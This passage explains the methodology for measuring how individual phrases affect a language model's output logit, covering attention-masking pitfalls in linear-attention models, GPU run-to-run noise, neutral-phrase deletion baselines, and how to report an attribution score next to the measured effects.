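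Two technical problems can distort the measurements. Blocking attention to a phrase doesn't fully hide it in models with linear-attention layers, such as some Qwen models. *Jevidence* notes that the hidden tokens still influence the output through those layers. Shilpika and colleagues also observed that log-probabilities can vary slightly between identical runs on a graphics processor, so it helps to run the unaltered text twice and ignore any score change no larger than the difference between those two runs.

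Deleting the neutral phrases shows roughly how much the output changes just because words are missing. If deleting "on a Tuesday" from a review changes the logit by 0.3, a gap of 0.2 for another phrase of that length is hard to interpret, but a gap of 2 probably reflects something besides broken grammar.

An explanation can then give the measured effects next to the sum. For the example, it might read: "REAT gives 'brilliant cast' a score of +0.19. The phrase raises the logit by 0.77 on its own, but in this review it lowers the logit by 0.21."
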